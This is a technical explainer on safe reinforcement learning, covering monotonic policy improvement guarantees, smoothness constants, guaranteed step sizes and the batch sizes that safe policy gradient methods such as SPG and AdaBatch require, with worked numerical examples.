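# The gap between theory and practice in safe reinforcement learning: conservative guarantees and the heuristics that replace them

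## What a guarantee of policy improvement promises

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. This approach has matched or beaten human players at several games, but on a robot or in a factory the trials are real, and a bad one may break something. Safe reinforcement learning covers the methods that try to limit such damage. Some of them guarantee mathematically that, with high probability, no step of learning makes the agent's behaviour worse. Algorithms that strictly keep this guarantee learn so slowly that practitioners turn to approximations, which learn faster but to which the proof no longer applies.

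### Policies, rewards and performance

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (for a robot arm, the angles and speeds of its joints), a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for predicting what comes next. The agent has to learn because it doesn't know the transition probabilities or the reward function in advance.

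A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stochastic policy π_θ(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s (or the probability density, if actions are continuous), where θ is the list of parameters, the numbers that learning adjusts. For example, a Gaussian policy for a one-dimensional state draws the action from a normal distribution with mean θs and fixed standard deviation σ. The randomness lets the agent explore. Averaging over random actions also makes performance vary smoothly with θ, even where the environment has jumps.

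The performance of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average:

J(θ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The average is over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the environment's random responses. A smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. Papini (2020), in *Safe Policy Optimization*, also interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, with every reward counted in full. An episode then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This average length, called the effective horizon, is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the absolute value of J is at most R/(1 − γ). Experimenters usually stop episodes after a fixed number of steps, which introduces little error if the limit is several effective horizons. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, stopping after 70 steps changes J by less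 than 0.01.

### Climbing an estimated gradient

Policy gradient methods treat J as a landscape over the parameters and walk uphill. At iteration k the agent runs its current policy for N episodes and records the trajectories, that is, the sequences of states, actions and rewards. From these it computes an estimate ĝₖ of the gradient ∇J(θₖ), the direction of steepest ascent, and then moves:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α ĝₖ

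The agent can estimate this gradient without knowing the transition probabilities, even though J depends on them. The probability of a trajectory is a product of factors, some from the environment and some from the policy, so its logarithm is a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the environment's terms have zero gradient. Each remaining term has gradient ∇ log π_θ(a|s), called the score, which the agent can compute. For the Gaussian policy above, the score is s(a − θs)/σ², and moving θ in that direction makes the action just taken more likely.

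REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, multiplies each trajectory's total discounted reward by the sum of its scores and averages over the N trajectories:

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ ( Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ) ( Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) )

GPOMDP, a refinement by Baxter and Bartlett from 2001, pairs each reward only with the scores of actions up to that moment, since later actions cannot have influenced it:

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ( Σ_{h≤t} ∇ log π_θ(aₕ|sₕ) )

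In both formulas, the states, actions and rewards are those of trajectory i. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average. The terms that GPOMDP drops average to zero, and dropping them typically makes the estimate vary less from batch to batch.

The step size α sets how far the parameters move along the estimated gradient, and the batch size N is the number of trajectories used to estimate it. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/N, so its typical error is proportional to 1/√N, and halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. A simulator can produce these in parallel, but a single physical robot has to run them one after another. A larger batch gives a more reliable direction and so justifies a longer step. People usually choose the step size and batch size by hand and keep them fixed throughout training.

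### Why performance can fall during learning

The update rule does not guarantee that J will rise. Suppose J(θ) = −θ², which peaks at θ = 0, and start at θ = 1, where J = −1 and the exact gradient is −2. A step size of 0.25 moves θ to 0.5 and raises J to −0.25. A step size of 1.2 moves θ past the peak to −1.4 and lowers J to −1.96, even though the direction was right. Sampling error can also make J fall. If a batch yields a gradient estimate of +1 instead of −2, a step of any size lowers J.

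The resulting ups and downs are called policy oscillation. *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2022) credits the diagnosis to work by Bertsekas and by Wagner in 2011, and notes that most reinforcement learning algorithms show it. In one of Papini's simulations, a control task with a three-dimensional state, GPOMDP oscillated with a step size of α = 1.3 but improved steadily with α = 0.13 and 100 trajectories per update. A smaller step chosen by hand can therefore be enough, even without a proof. But the user found this out by trying both values, which is hazardous on real equipment.

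How much a dip in performance matters depends on where the agent learns. If it trains in a simulator and only the final policy ever controls the machine, a bad intermediate policy wastes some computing time. Without a reliable simulator, the agent has to at least finish learning on the machine, where each intermediate policy has physical consequences. A proof that the parameters eventually converge to a good policy doesn't rule out harm during training. A high total reward doesn't either, because large gains can offset a large loss in the total even when the damage is permanent. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot's torque limit, which can cause irreversible hardware damage if exceeded even once.

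### Monotonic improvement

The most direct remedy is to forbid the dips. Monotonic improvement requires that each new policy perform at least as well as the one before it, J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ J(θₖ) for every k. The new parameters depend on a random batch of trajectories, and a batch can always mislead, so the usual requirement allows for a small failure probability δ:

P( J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ J(θₖ) | θₖ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee concerns J, which is an average, so a policy with a higher J can still have terrible individual episodes. The failure probability δ limits how often an update may lower performance, but not by how much. It also applies to each update separately, so with δ = 0.05, a hundred updates could have up to five expected failures. To cover a whole run, Papini and colleagues divide δ among the updates. Each of K updates gets δ/K, or, if the number of updates isn't known in advance, update k gets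 δ/(k(k + 1)). The shares add up to no more than δ, so the chance of any failure during the run is at most δ.

The condition also sets no minimum rate of improvement. An algorithm that never changes its parameters satisfies it, so the interesting question about any guaranteed method is how much it learns under the constraint.

A guarantee that performance does not fall ensures that nothing bad happens only if the reward records all the harm that anyone cares about and the first policy is already acceptable. If both assumptions hold, every later policy is safe too. The assumption about the first policy is often reasonable, because many machines already have a working controller to start from. The assumption about the reward is harder to justify. If a warehouse robot's reward counts parcels moved but ignores wear on the gearbox, learning could raise J at every update while wearing the gearbox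 out, without violating the guarantee. Papini concedes that the assumption about the reward may be too strong for most real applications. He adopts it to isolate the harm that comes from an agent's incomplete knowledge while it learns, and he presents the result as a complement to other safety measures.

The technical assumptions are mild by comparison. Papini and colleagues need an upper bound on the size of the reward and a policy class with well-behaved scores, such as Gaussian policies with fixed σ, but they place no regularity conditions on the environment.

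### Cost limits and one-off tests

Much of the literature instead defines safety as keeping costs within a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer leaves the reward unchanged and adds a separate cost signal c(s, a), for example for energy use or for entering a forbidden area. The agent maximises reward subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c is the expected discounted sum of costs and d is the permitted level. Meeting this limit doesn't guarantee policy improvement, or vice versa, since a policy can stay within the limit and earn less reward than its predecessor, or earn more and exceed the limit. A limit on expected cost also allows violations in individual episodes, so Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish it from the much stricter requirement that a limit hold at every time step, as the torque example requires.

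Another approach tests a policy once, before deployment. The user sets a minimum performance J₀, often that of the current controller, and the algorithm may return a new policy only if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its performance is at least J₀. The High Confidence Policy Improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues (2015) uses recorded trajectories to find a promising candidate policy and returns it only if it passes a statistical test.

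Papini treats monotonic improvement as the online extension of a test against a fixed baseline, with the current policy becoming the new baseline at every update. This requirement is considerably stricter. If the old controller scores 50 and learning has raised the score to 100, a fall to 60 still passes the fixed-baseline test but violates monotonic improvement.

### Unknown curvature and sampling error

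Proofs of monotonic improvement start from a lower bound on the change in performance. The bound is the gain predicted from the gradient minus a penalty for uncertainty. If it is positive, the update is guaranteed to improve performance.

Part of the penalty comes from curvature. The gradient gives the slope only at the current parameters, and the slope may soon flatten or reverse. The proof therefore uses a smoothness constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change as the parameters change, and a large L forces a small step. The rest of the penalty comes from estimating the gradient from samples. The proof uses an error bound ε_δ such that the estimated gradient lies within ε_δ/√N of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, so a large ε_δ requires a large batch size N.

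In the rigorous versions, both numbers are worst-case bounds computed from quantities such as the maximum reward, the discount factor and the policy's standard deviation, and they must hold for every environment consistent with those quantities. An easy task gets the same L as the hardest one with the same maximum reward. A method is over-conservative when its guarantee makes it take far smaller steps, or collect far more data, than the task requires. Papini and colleagues expect their own algorithm to be over-conservative in most problems of interest, because constants that are easy to compute can still be very large. Slow learning is also a safety problem, because an agent that needs a million episodes to leave a mediocre policy performs at a mediocre level throughout them.

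*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), the preprint of the 2022 article, already proposed heuristic versions that would use data more efficiently, in the hope that they would still behave safely without the formal guarantee. Papini's thesis supplies one and calls it semi-safe, a term from Thomas and colleagues for a method whose guarantee holds only if some approximation is accurate. Here the approximation is that the estimated gradient, an average over many trajectories, follows a normal distribution, so the spread within the batch can be used to estimate how large the error is likely to be. The central limit theorem supports this for large N but gives much less support for small N. The approximation replaces only the worst-case ε_δ. The smoothness constant is unchanged, so each step is as cautious as before and any saving has to come from smaller batches.

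## Why the guaranteed step size is so small

Even with the exact gradient ∇J(θ), an agent would have to take short steps because of curvature. For ordinary policies, the proven values of the smoothness constant L range from hundreds to millions.

### From smoothness to a safe step

J is L-smooth if, for any two parameter vectors θ and θ′,

‖∇J(θ′) − ∇J(θ)‖ ≤ L ‖θ′ − θ‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. In other words, the second derivative of J never exceeds L in absolute value, in any direction. Now let the parameters move from θ to θ + Δ. After a fraction u of the way, the gradient differs from the initial one by at most Lu‖Δ‖, so the slope along the path falls short of the initial slope by at most Lu‖Δ‖². Adding up this shortfall from u = 0 to u = 1 gives L‖Δ‖²/2. For a gradient step, Δ = α∇J, the result is

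J(θ + α∇J) − J(θ) ≥ α‖∇J‖² − (α²L/2)‖∇J‖²

The gain grows with α and the penalty with α². The right-hand side is positive for any α below 2/L and largest at α = 1/L, where the guaranteed improvement is ‖∇J‖²/(2L). Since L doesn't depend on θ, the same step size works throughout training. Papini points out that standard convergence proofs for gradient methods also use step sizes of this kind.

For J(θ) = −θ², the earlier example of overshooting, L is 2. From θ = 1, a step size of 1/L = 0.5 lands on the peak, and the gain of 1 equals the guaranteed gain. The bound is exact here because the curvature equals L everywhere. If the user knew only that L was at most 200, the recommended step size would be 0.005. Each update would then cover 1% of the remaining distance to the peak, and moving θ from 1 to 0.01 would take about 460 updates.

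### Smoothing policies

The user can find a valid L without knowing the environment, because the policy's randomness smooths out any jumps. Papini defines a class of policies as smoothing if three constants ξ₁, ξ₂ and ξ₃ exist such that, for every state and every θ,

E‖∇ log π_θ(a|s)‖ ≤ ξ₁

E‖∇ log π_θ(a|s)‖² ≤ ξ₂

E‖∇² log π_θ(a|s)‖ ≤ ξ₃

The averages are over the actions the policy draws in state s. The constants ξ₁ and ξ₂ bound the length of the score, and ξ₃ bounds how fast the score changes with θ.

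A Gaussian policy with mean θᵀφ(s) and fixed standard deviation σ has the score φ(s)(a − θᵀφ(s))/σ², where φ(s) is a vector of state features with maximum length M. The action's deviation from the mean, divided by σ, is a standard normal variable x, so the score has length ‖φ(s)‖·|x|/σ. The average of |x| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average of x² is 1, which gives ξ₁ ≈ 0.80M/σ and ξ₂ = M²/σ². The second derivative of log π_θ is −φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ/σ² for every action, so ξ₃ is also M²/σ².

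A softmax policy, the usual choice for a finite set of actions, picks action a with probability proportional to exp(θᵀφ(s, a)/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. For softmax policies, Papini derives ξ₁ = 2M/τ, ξ₂ = 4M²/τ² and ξ₃ = 2M²/τ².

If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the performance of any smoothing policy is L-smooth with

L = R/(1 − γ)² · ( 2γξ₁²/(1 − γ) + ξ₂ + ξ₃ )

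This is the formula in the thesis. The 2022 article, *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, also gives a sharper constant, which Yuan, Gower and Lazaric proved in 2021:

L⋆ = R(ξ₂ + ξ₃)/(1 − γ)²

With R, M, σ and τ all equal to 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Policy and constant | Formula | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, L | 2M²R/(σ²(1 − γ)²) · (1 + 2γ/(π(1 − γ))) | 1,346 | 1.28 million |
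| Gaussian, L⋆ | 2M²R/(σ²(1 − γ)²) | 200 | 20,000 |
| Softmax, L | 2M²R/(τ²(1 − γ)²) · (3 + 4γ/(1 − γ)) | 7,800 | 7.98 million |
| Softmax, L⋆ | 6M²R/(τ²(1 − γ)²) | 600 | 60,000 |

(In the first row, π is the number 3.14….) For the Gaussian policy at γ = 0.99, the step size 1/L is less than one millionth, and 1/L⋆ is 0.00005. Researchers still derive such constants for new problems. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contains modified versions for regularised objectives, which the standard results don't cover.

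### What each factor stands for

The factor R partly reflects the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles both the gradient and L, so the parameter change, ∇J/L, stays the same. R makes the guarantee conservative when the largest possible reward is much larger in magnitude than the typical one. Suppose a robot normally receives a reward between −1 and 1 per step, but a crash gives a reward of −100. The crash penalty makes L a hundred times larger and the steps a hundred times shorter, even if the robot never gets close to crashing.

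The factor M²/σ² measures how strongly a change in the parameters shifts the distribution of actions. Moving θ by a distance h can shift the mean action by Mh, or Mh/σ standard deviations. The worst case for this factor is an environment where the features always have their maximum length and a shift of about one standard deviation completely changes the outcome.

The powers of 1/(1 − γ) arise because the same parameters govern every action in the episode. The reward at step t can depend on all t + 1 actions so far, and the discounted sum of these counts, Σ γᵗ(t + 1), equals 1/(1 − γ)². The bound therefore allows for an environment in which every action keeps its full influence on all later rewards. In many tasks that influence fades. If each reward depended only on the last five actions, 5/(1 − γ) could replace 1/(1 − γ)², reducing the factor from 10,000 to 500 at γ = 0.99.

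### Slack in the proof and the true worst case

L and L⋆ cover the same environments and policies, so the difference between them comes entirely from looseness in the older proof. For the Gaussian policy with all constants equal to 1, L⋆ permits steps 6.7 times as long as L does at γ = 0.9 and 64 times as long at γ = 0.99, with the same guarantee.

The slack comes from how the older proof bounds products of scores from different time steps. These products appear in the second derivative of J, and the proof replaces each factor with the largest average length it can have, as if all the scores in an episode pointed the same way. But each score averages to zero given everything that happened before it, so products of scores from different steps also average to zero. As in a random walk, the mean squared length of the sum of scores therefore grows at most linearly, with a bound of nξ₂ over n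 steps, whereas for aligned scores it would be proportional to n².

The sharper constant follows in a few lines. The second derivative of the expected reward at step t is

E[ rₜ ( SSᵀ + H ) ]

where S is the sum of the t + 1 scores so far and H is the sum of the corresponding second derivatives of log π_θ. Its size is at most R(t + 1)(ξ₂ + ξ₃). Weighting by γᵗ and summing over t gives L⋆.

A better proof could not bring the Gaussian constant far below L⋆, as the following environment shows. The state records how many actions the agent has taken and their running total. The policy ignores the state and draws each action from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, so at θ = 0 the total of n actions has standard deviation √n. The reward is +1 when the total lies within √n of zero and −1 otherwise. Performance then has a peak at θ = 0, where its second derivative is −0.97/(1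 − γ)², or about −97 at γ = 0.9. Any constant that covers all environments with R = M = σ = 1 must therefore be at least 97, so L⋆ = 200 is at most about twice as large as necessary. Close to this peak, a step size above 0.021 lowers performance.

In another environment, the reward is cos(a), where a is the latest action, and depends on nothing else. R, M and σ are still 1, so L⋆ is still 200. Performance is now 0.61·cos(θ)/(1 − γ), and at γ = 0.9 its second derivative never exceeds 6.1. A step size of 0.16 would therefore be safe, about 33 times the guaranteed 0.005. At γ = 0.99 the ratio is about 330. No better proof could recover this factor from R, M, σ and γ alone, because they are the same in both environments, so the user would have to know or measure something more about the task.

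The softmax constants are also looser than they need to be. Papini bounds the score by its largest possible length, 2M/τ. But the score is the chosen action's feature vector minus the policy's average feature vector, divided by τ. Its mean squared length is therefore a variance and cannot exceed M²/τ². The same argument gives ξ₃ = M²/τ². With these values, the softmax L⋆ falls by a factor of three and equals the Gaussian L⋆ with τ in place of σ.

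### The 2013 bound and its flaw

The first improvement bound specific to policy gradients dates from 2013, when Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, in *Adaptive Step-Size for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived one for Gaussian policies. They started from a general inequality that compares two policies by the difference in their action probabilities, an idea that trust-region methods also use. For a step along the exact gradient, their simplified bound is

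J(θ + α∇J) − J(θ) ≥ α‖∇J‖² − α² · RM²/(σ²(1 − γ)²) · ( |A|/(√(2π)σ) + γ/(2(1 − γ)) ) · ‖∇J‖₁²

Here |A| is the volume of the action space (for a single action variable, the length of its range), and ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The best step size now depends on the current gradient, so it changes from one update to the next.

The volume of the action space, |A|, appears in the guarantee because Pirotta and colleagues bound the second derivative of the policy's density by its maximum and then integrate that constant over all actions. This step is crude because the true second derivative is almost zero for actions far from the mean. A Gaussian policy can in principle produce any real number as an action, so |A| is infinite and the guaranteed step is zero. The bound is therefore useful only when the actions have a limited range.

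The 2013 bound can be competitive when the range of actions is limited. For one parameter with R = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and actions between −1 and 1, its penalty corresponds to an L of about 1,060, slightly better than the thesis's 1,346. It becomes worse once the range is longer than about 5.6. Papini acknowledges that his penalty is not always smaller, but he expects a large practical benefit from replacing ‖∇J‖₁ with the Euclidean length, which can be smaller by a factor of up to √d for d parameters. That benefit is less certain because M limits each feature separately in the 2013 bound, while in his it limits the length of the whole feature vector, which can be up to √d times as large as the largest feature.

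The 2013 theorem for estimated gradients has a more serious problem. Papini noticed that its formula contains the estimated gradient, but the update still follows the exact gradient. A real agent has to move along its estimate ĝ, so the first-order gain is α times the inner product of ĝ and ∇J, which can be negative, rather than α‖∇J‖².

For example, suppose there are two parameters, the gradient estimate is (1.1, 0.5), each component may be off by up to 1, and the true gradient is (0.1, −0.5). The 2013 formula subtracts the possible error from each component, leaving (0.1, 0), which implies an improvement for a small enough α. But the inner product of the estimate and the true gradient is 0.11 − 0.25 = −0.14, so a small step along the estimate lowers performance. The formula treats the second component as harmless, although its sign is wrong. This can't happen with a single parameter, because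 a positive bound implies that the sign is right. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* describes its own guarantee as the first rigorous one for updates along an estimated gradient.

### Nearly deterministic policies

L is proportional to 1/σ², so reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 makes the guaranteed step a hundred times shorter. This dependence is unavoidable if the environment may contain jumps. For example, suppose the reward is +1 for a positive action and −1 for a negative one, γ = 0.9, and the action is drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ. At σ = 1, performance J rises gradually as θ crosses zero, and its second derivative peaks at about 4.8. At σ = 0.1, the same rise happens over a tenth of the distance, and the second derivative reaches 484. As σ approaches zero, J approaches a step function and L grows without bound.

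With the reward cos(a), however, the second derivative stays below 10 for every σ, while L⋆ rises from 200 at σ = 1 to 20,000 at σ = 0.1. The guarantee is therefore most pessimistic when the environment is smooth and the policy is precise. This combination is common in control engineering, where the user usually wants a final controller with little randomness.

Pirotta and colleagues measured the effect of σ in 2013 on a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a simple control task in which the next state is a linear function of state and action and the cost is quadratic. The task allowed them to compute every quantity in their bound exactly, so they could use a less conservative version than the simplified one above. With γ = 0.95, they counted the updates that exact gradient ascent needed to bring θ from 0 to within 0.01 of its best value, −0.6037:

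| σ | Guaranteed step | Fixed step 0.0001 | Fixed step 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24,106 | 1,675 | 17,138 |
| 1 | 3,279 | 499 | 5,120 |
| 2 | 598 | diverged | 1,287 |

At σ = 0.5 the guaranteed step needed 14 times as many updates as the better of the two fixed steps. At σ = 2 it was the fastest of the three, though the fixed steps differed by a factor of ten and a value between them might have been faster. More randomness therefore permits longer safe steps, but it also makes the agent's behaviour erratic, which Pirotta and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem in real applications.

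An algorithm that learns σ along with θ loses the guarantee, because the constants are unbounded if σ can get arbitrarily close to zero. Papini suggests a simple remedy, a lower bound on σ. That bound then determines L. If σ may fall to 0.1, the user has to start with the short step that σ = 0.1 requires, unless the algorithm adapts its step to the current σ.

### Assuming a smooth environment

The alternative is to rule out jumps by assumption. In *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes*, Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015) assume that the transitions, the reward function and the policy are all Lipschitz, meaning that the output of each changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They prove that performance and its gradient are then Lipschitz in the policy parameters, and they use the resulting constants to choose updates with guaranteed improvement.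 Because the smoothness comes from the environment rather than from the policy's noise, the results also cover deterministic policies, for which the bounds based on smoothing policies give no guarantee. They tested the method on the LQR, a mass-spring-damper system and a ship-steering task, all of which have smooth dynamics.

To use such a bound, the user must know the Lipschitz constants, which measure how sharply the environment can respond, whereas the bounds for smoothing policies require only the maximum reward. An engineer may be able to derive these constants from the equations of motion if the machine is well understood. But the Lipschitz assumption may be false for a robot that touches objects, because a tiny change in a finger's position can determine whether a cup stands or falls.

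The Lipschitz constant can be large even when the Lipschitz assumption holds. Suppose two nearby states can move apart by a factor of K at each step. After t steps the difference has grown by a factor of Kᵗ, and its total discounted effect is the sum of (γK)ᵗ over all steps, which is finite only if γK is less than 1. At γ = 0.99, K must stay below about 1.01. A stable system like the mass-spring-damper can meet this condition, but an inverted pendulum, whose small deviations grow quickly, meets it only if the policy already stabilises it.

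## How many trajectories a guaranteed update needs

A step size of 1/L is safe along the exact gradient, but an agent has to follow an estimate ĝ averaged over N trajectories. Making ĝ reliable enough to guarantee one update can take tens of thousands of trajectories, even in a task with a single parameter.

### From a noisy gradient to a safe update

Suppose the estimate lies within ε_δ/√N of the true gradient, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. To first order, a step αĝ raises performance by α times the inner product of ĝ and ∇J. Without any error this product would be ‖ĝ‖². The error can reduce it by at most ‖ĝ‖·ε_δ/√N, which happens when the error points in the same direction as ĝ. After subtracting the curvature penalty, the bound is

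J(θ + αĝ) − J(θ) ≥ α‖ĝ‖( ‖ĝ‖ − ε_δ/√N ) − (α²L/2)‖ĝ‖²

No step has a positive guarantee until N exceeds ε_δ²/‖ĝ‖², because up to that point the whole estimate could be noise.

The user could fix N and adapt the step size. The best step size is then (1/L)(1 − ε_δ/(√N‖ĝ‖)), which approaches 1/L as N grows. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* derives this rule but advises against using it. When the estimated gradient is too small for the chosen N, the user has to stop or collect more data, so one unlucky estimate can end learning early. A very large N avoids this but wastes trajectories in the early updates, when the gradient is large and a small batch would be enough.

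The article's own algorithm, Safe Policy Gradient (SPG), instead fixes the step size and adapts the batch. It chooses both to maximise the guaranteed gain per trajectory. Let x be the error bound as a fraction of the estimated gradient's length, x = ε_δ/(√N‖ĝ‖). With the best step for that x, the guaranteed gain is ‖ĝ‖²(1 − x)²/(2L), and the batch contains ε_δ²/(x²‖ĝ‖²) trajectories. The gain per trajectory is therefore proportional to x²(1 − x)², which peaks at x = 1/2. So the agent should collect data until the error bound is half as long as the estimated gradient:

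α = 1/(2L),  N ≥ 4ε_δ²/‖ĝ‖²,  guaranteed gain ‖ĝ‖²/(8L)

An exact gradient of the same length would allow twice the step and guarantee four times the gain.

The required N depends on ĝ, which the agent can compute only after it has collected the batch. SPG deals with this by growing the batch one trajectory at a time:

1. Run the current policy for one trajectory and add it to the batch.
2. Recompute ĝ from the whole batch.
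3. If the batch has fewer than 4ε_δ²/‖ĝ‖² trajectories, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise change θ by ĝ/(2L), discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

Checking after every trajectory gives the agent many chances to stop on a misleadingly long estimate, so the rigorous version also tightens δ at each check. Users who want faster learning can double the step size to 1/L with the same batches. The guaranteed gain then drops to zero, but performance is still guaranteed not to fall.

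### An error bound from the variance

The simplest way to obtain ε_δ is with Chebyshev's inequality. The probability that a random vector lies further than t from its mean is at most its variance divided by t². If the estimate from one trajectory has variance at most ν², the average over N trajectories has variance at most ν²/N. Setting ν²/(Nt²) equal to δ gives t = ν/√(δN), so ε_δ = ν/√δ.

For GPOMDP with episodes of T steps, *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* proves the variance bound

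ν² = ξ₂R²(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)³

GPOMDP multiplies the reward at step t by a sum of t + 1 scores. The mean squared length of this sum is at most (t + 1)ξ₂, as in the derivation of L⋆. Adding up the discounted contributions over t gives the powers of 1/(1 − γ).

For a Gaussian policy with γ = 0.9, T = 10, δ = 0.05 and R = M = σ = 1, ν² is about 651 and ε_δ is √(651/0.05), or about 114. If the estimated gradient has length 1, SPG needs 4 × 114² ≈ 52,000 trajectories, or 520,000 actions. With L = 200, the update then moves the parameters by 0.0025 and guarantees a gain in J of at least 0.000625, where J can range from −6.5 to 6.5. The actual gain is usually larger. If the estimate is exact, the gain is between 0.0019 and 0.0031.

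The batches grow as the policy approaches an optimum, because the gradient shrinks towards zero. At a gradient length of 0.1, the batch rises to 5.2 million trajectories and the guaranteed gain falls to 0.00000625. The guaranteed gain per trajectory is proportional to the fourth power of the gradient's length. At the optimum, ĝ is only noise. As long as the error bound holds, its length is at most ε_δ/√N, but the stopping rule requires 2ε_δ/√N, so SPG keeps collecting data and never updates again. If the true gradient is not zero, the expected batch size is finite.

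The batch size of 52,000 trajectories is partly due to a loose step in the variance proof. The last line replaces the sum of γᵗ(t + 1) over ten steps, which is 30.3, with its limit for infinitely long episodes, which is 100. Keeping the exact sum reduces ν² to 197 and the batch to about 16,000. Using the limit also makes the variance bound for GPOMDP higher than the 424 for REINFORCE, although GPOMDP typically has lower variance.

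A better proof could not lower the variance bound of 197 below 130. If every reward is 1 and the policy's single feature is always 1, the variance of GPOMDP is 130, and the bound must cover every environment with these constants. In practice, users often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the rewards before computing the estimate. In this environment, a baseline of 1 would remove all the noise, but the worst-case bound does not account for baselines.

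### What other inequalities need to know

Chebyshev's inequality makes the batch size proportional to 1/δ, so cutting the failure probability δ by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trajectories. The requirement is this strict because the inequality must hold even for an error that has magnitude ν/√(δN) with probability δ and is zero otherwise. Averages over many independent trajectories rarely behave like this, and inequalities that use more information about the distribution need far less data at small δ.

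If the individual values all lie in an interval of width B, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average of N values is within B√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The batch size needed for a given accuracy therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. But the bound ignores the variance, so it is the same whether the values spread across the whole interval or cluster in a small part of it.

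Bernstein's inequality uses both the range and an upper bound on the variance. Its main term is proportional to the standard deviation, and the range appears only in a term that shrinks with 1/N instead of 1/√N. The empirical Bernstein inequality estimates the variance from the sample. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives the version that Maurer and Pontil (2009) proved in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. For n independent values between 0 and 1 with sample variance ν̂, the probability that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at least

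√( 2ν̂ ln(2/δ)/n ) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

is at most δ. The 2 inside the logarithm pays for the possibility that the sample variance is itself too low.

The table compares the four inequalities for 10,000 values between 0 and 1 with a variance of 0.01. Each entry is the largest error, in either direction, that the inequality allows with probability 1 − δ.

| Inequality | What the user must know | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.0005 |
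|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | Variance bound | 0.0045 | 0.0447 |
| Hoeffding | Range | 0.0136 | 0.0204 |
| Bernstein | Variance bound and range | 0.0028 | 0.0043 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Range | 0.0040 | 0.0063 |

The Chebyshev and Bernstein entries assume that the user knows the exact variance. If the user knows only that it is at most 0.25, the maximum for values between 0 and 1, then at δ = 0.05 the Chebyshev bound rises to 0.022 and the Bernstein bound to 0.014, while the empirical Bernstein bound stays at 0.0040. Policy gradient methods usually have this problem because their variance bounds are for the worst-case environment, and the variance in the actual environment is often much lower.

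### Why the choice of policy matters

The empirical Bernstein inequality needs a known range for the variable because a sample can miss rare, extreme values. Suppose a variable equals one million with probability 0.0001 and is otherwise zero. Its mean is 100, but about 90% of samples of size 1,000 contain only zeros and so have a sample variance of zero. Without a known limit on the values, the sample variance can't rule out extreme values that the sample missed.

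A softmax policy limits the length of the gradient estimate because its score is never longer than 2M/τ. With T = 10, γ = 0.9 and R = M = τ = 1, the estimate from one trajectory cannot be longer than about 61. The score of a Gaussian policy is proportional to the action's distance from the mean, which has no upper limit. A single trajectory can then produce an arbitrarily long gradient estimate, however small the rewards are, so the empirical Bernstein inequality does not apply.

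For softmax policies, an empirical Bernstein bound can require far fewer trajectories than a Hoeffding-type bound. With one parameter, the constants above and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding-type bound in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* gives ε_δ ≈ 375. If the estimated gradient has length 1, it takes about 560,000 trajectories for the error bound to fall to half that length. The paper's empirical Bernstein bound reaches the same level after about 9,000 if the sample variance is 25. Even with zero sample variance it would take 2,700, because the bound also includes a term that depends on the range.

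For Gaussian policies the article uses another property. Large deviations of a normal variable are possible but extremely rare, and this is enough to prove a bound that depends on the logarithm of 1/δ:

ε_δ = (4MR_T/σ) √( 14 d ln(6/δ) )

Here d is the number of parameters. For GPOMDP, R_T is R times the sum of γᵗ(t + 1) over the episode, which is 30.3 in the example. The factor d appears because the proof bounds the error along a finite set of directions dense enough to represent all the others, and the size of this set grows exponentially with d.

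This bound has large constants. In the example, with one parameter, ε_δ is 991 instead of Chebyshev's 114, and the batch grows from 52,000 to 3.9 million trajectories. Dividing δ among the checks after every trajectory raises the batch size to about 32 million. With only one check per batch, this bound would be tighter than Chebyshev's only for δ below about 0.0003. The article's conclusion calls for tighter inequalities for Gaussian policies.

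### AdaBatch

Before SPG, *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) introduced the idea of maximising the guaranteed gain per trajectory. Its method, which later work calls AdaBatch, applies only to Gaussian policies and builds on the 2013 bound of Pirotta and colleagues. The penalty in that bound is a constant, here called c, times the square of the total absolute change in the parameters. The constant depends on R, M, σ, γ and the volume of the action space.

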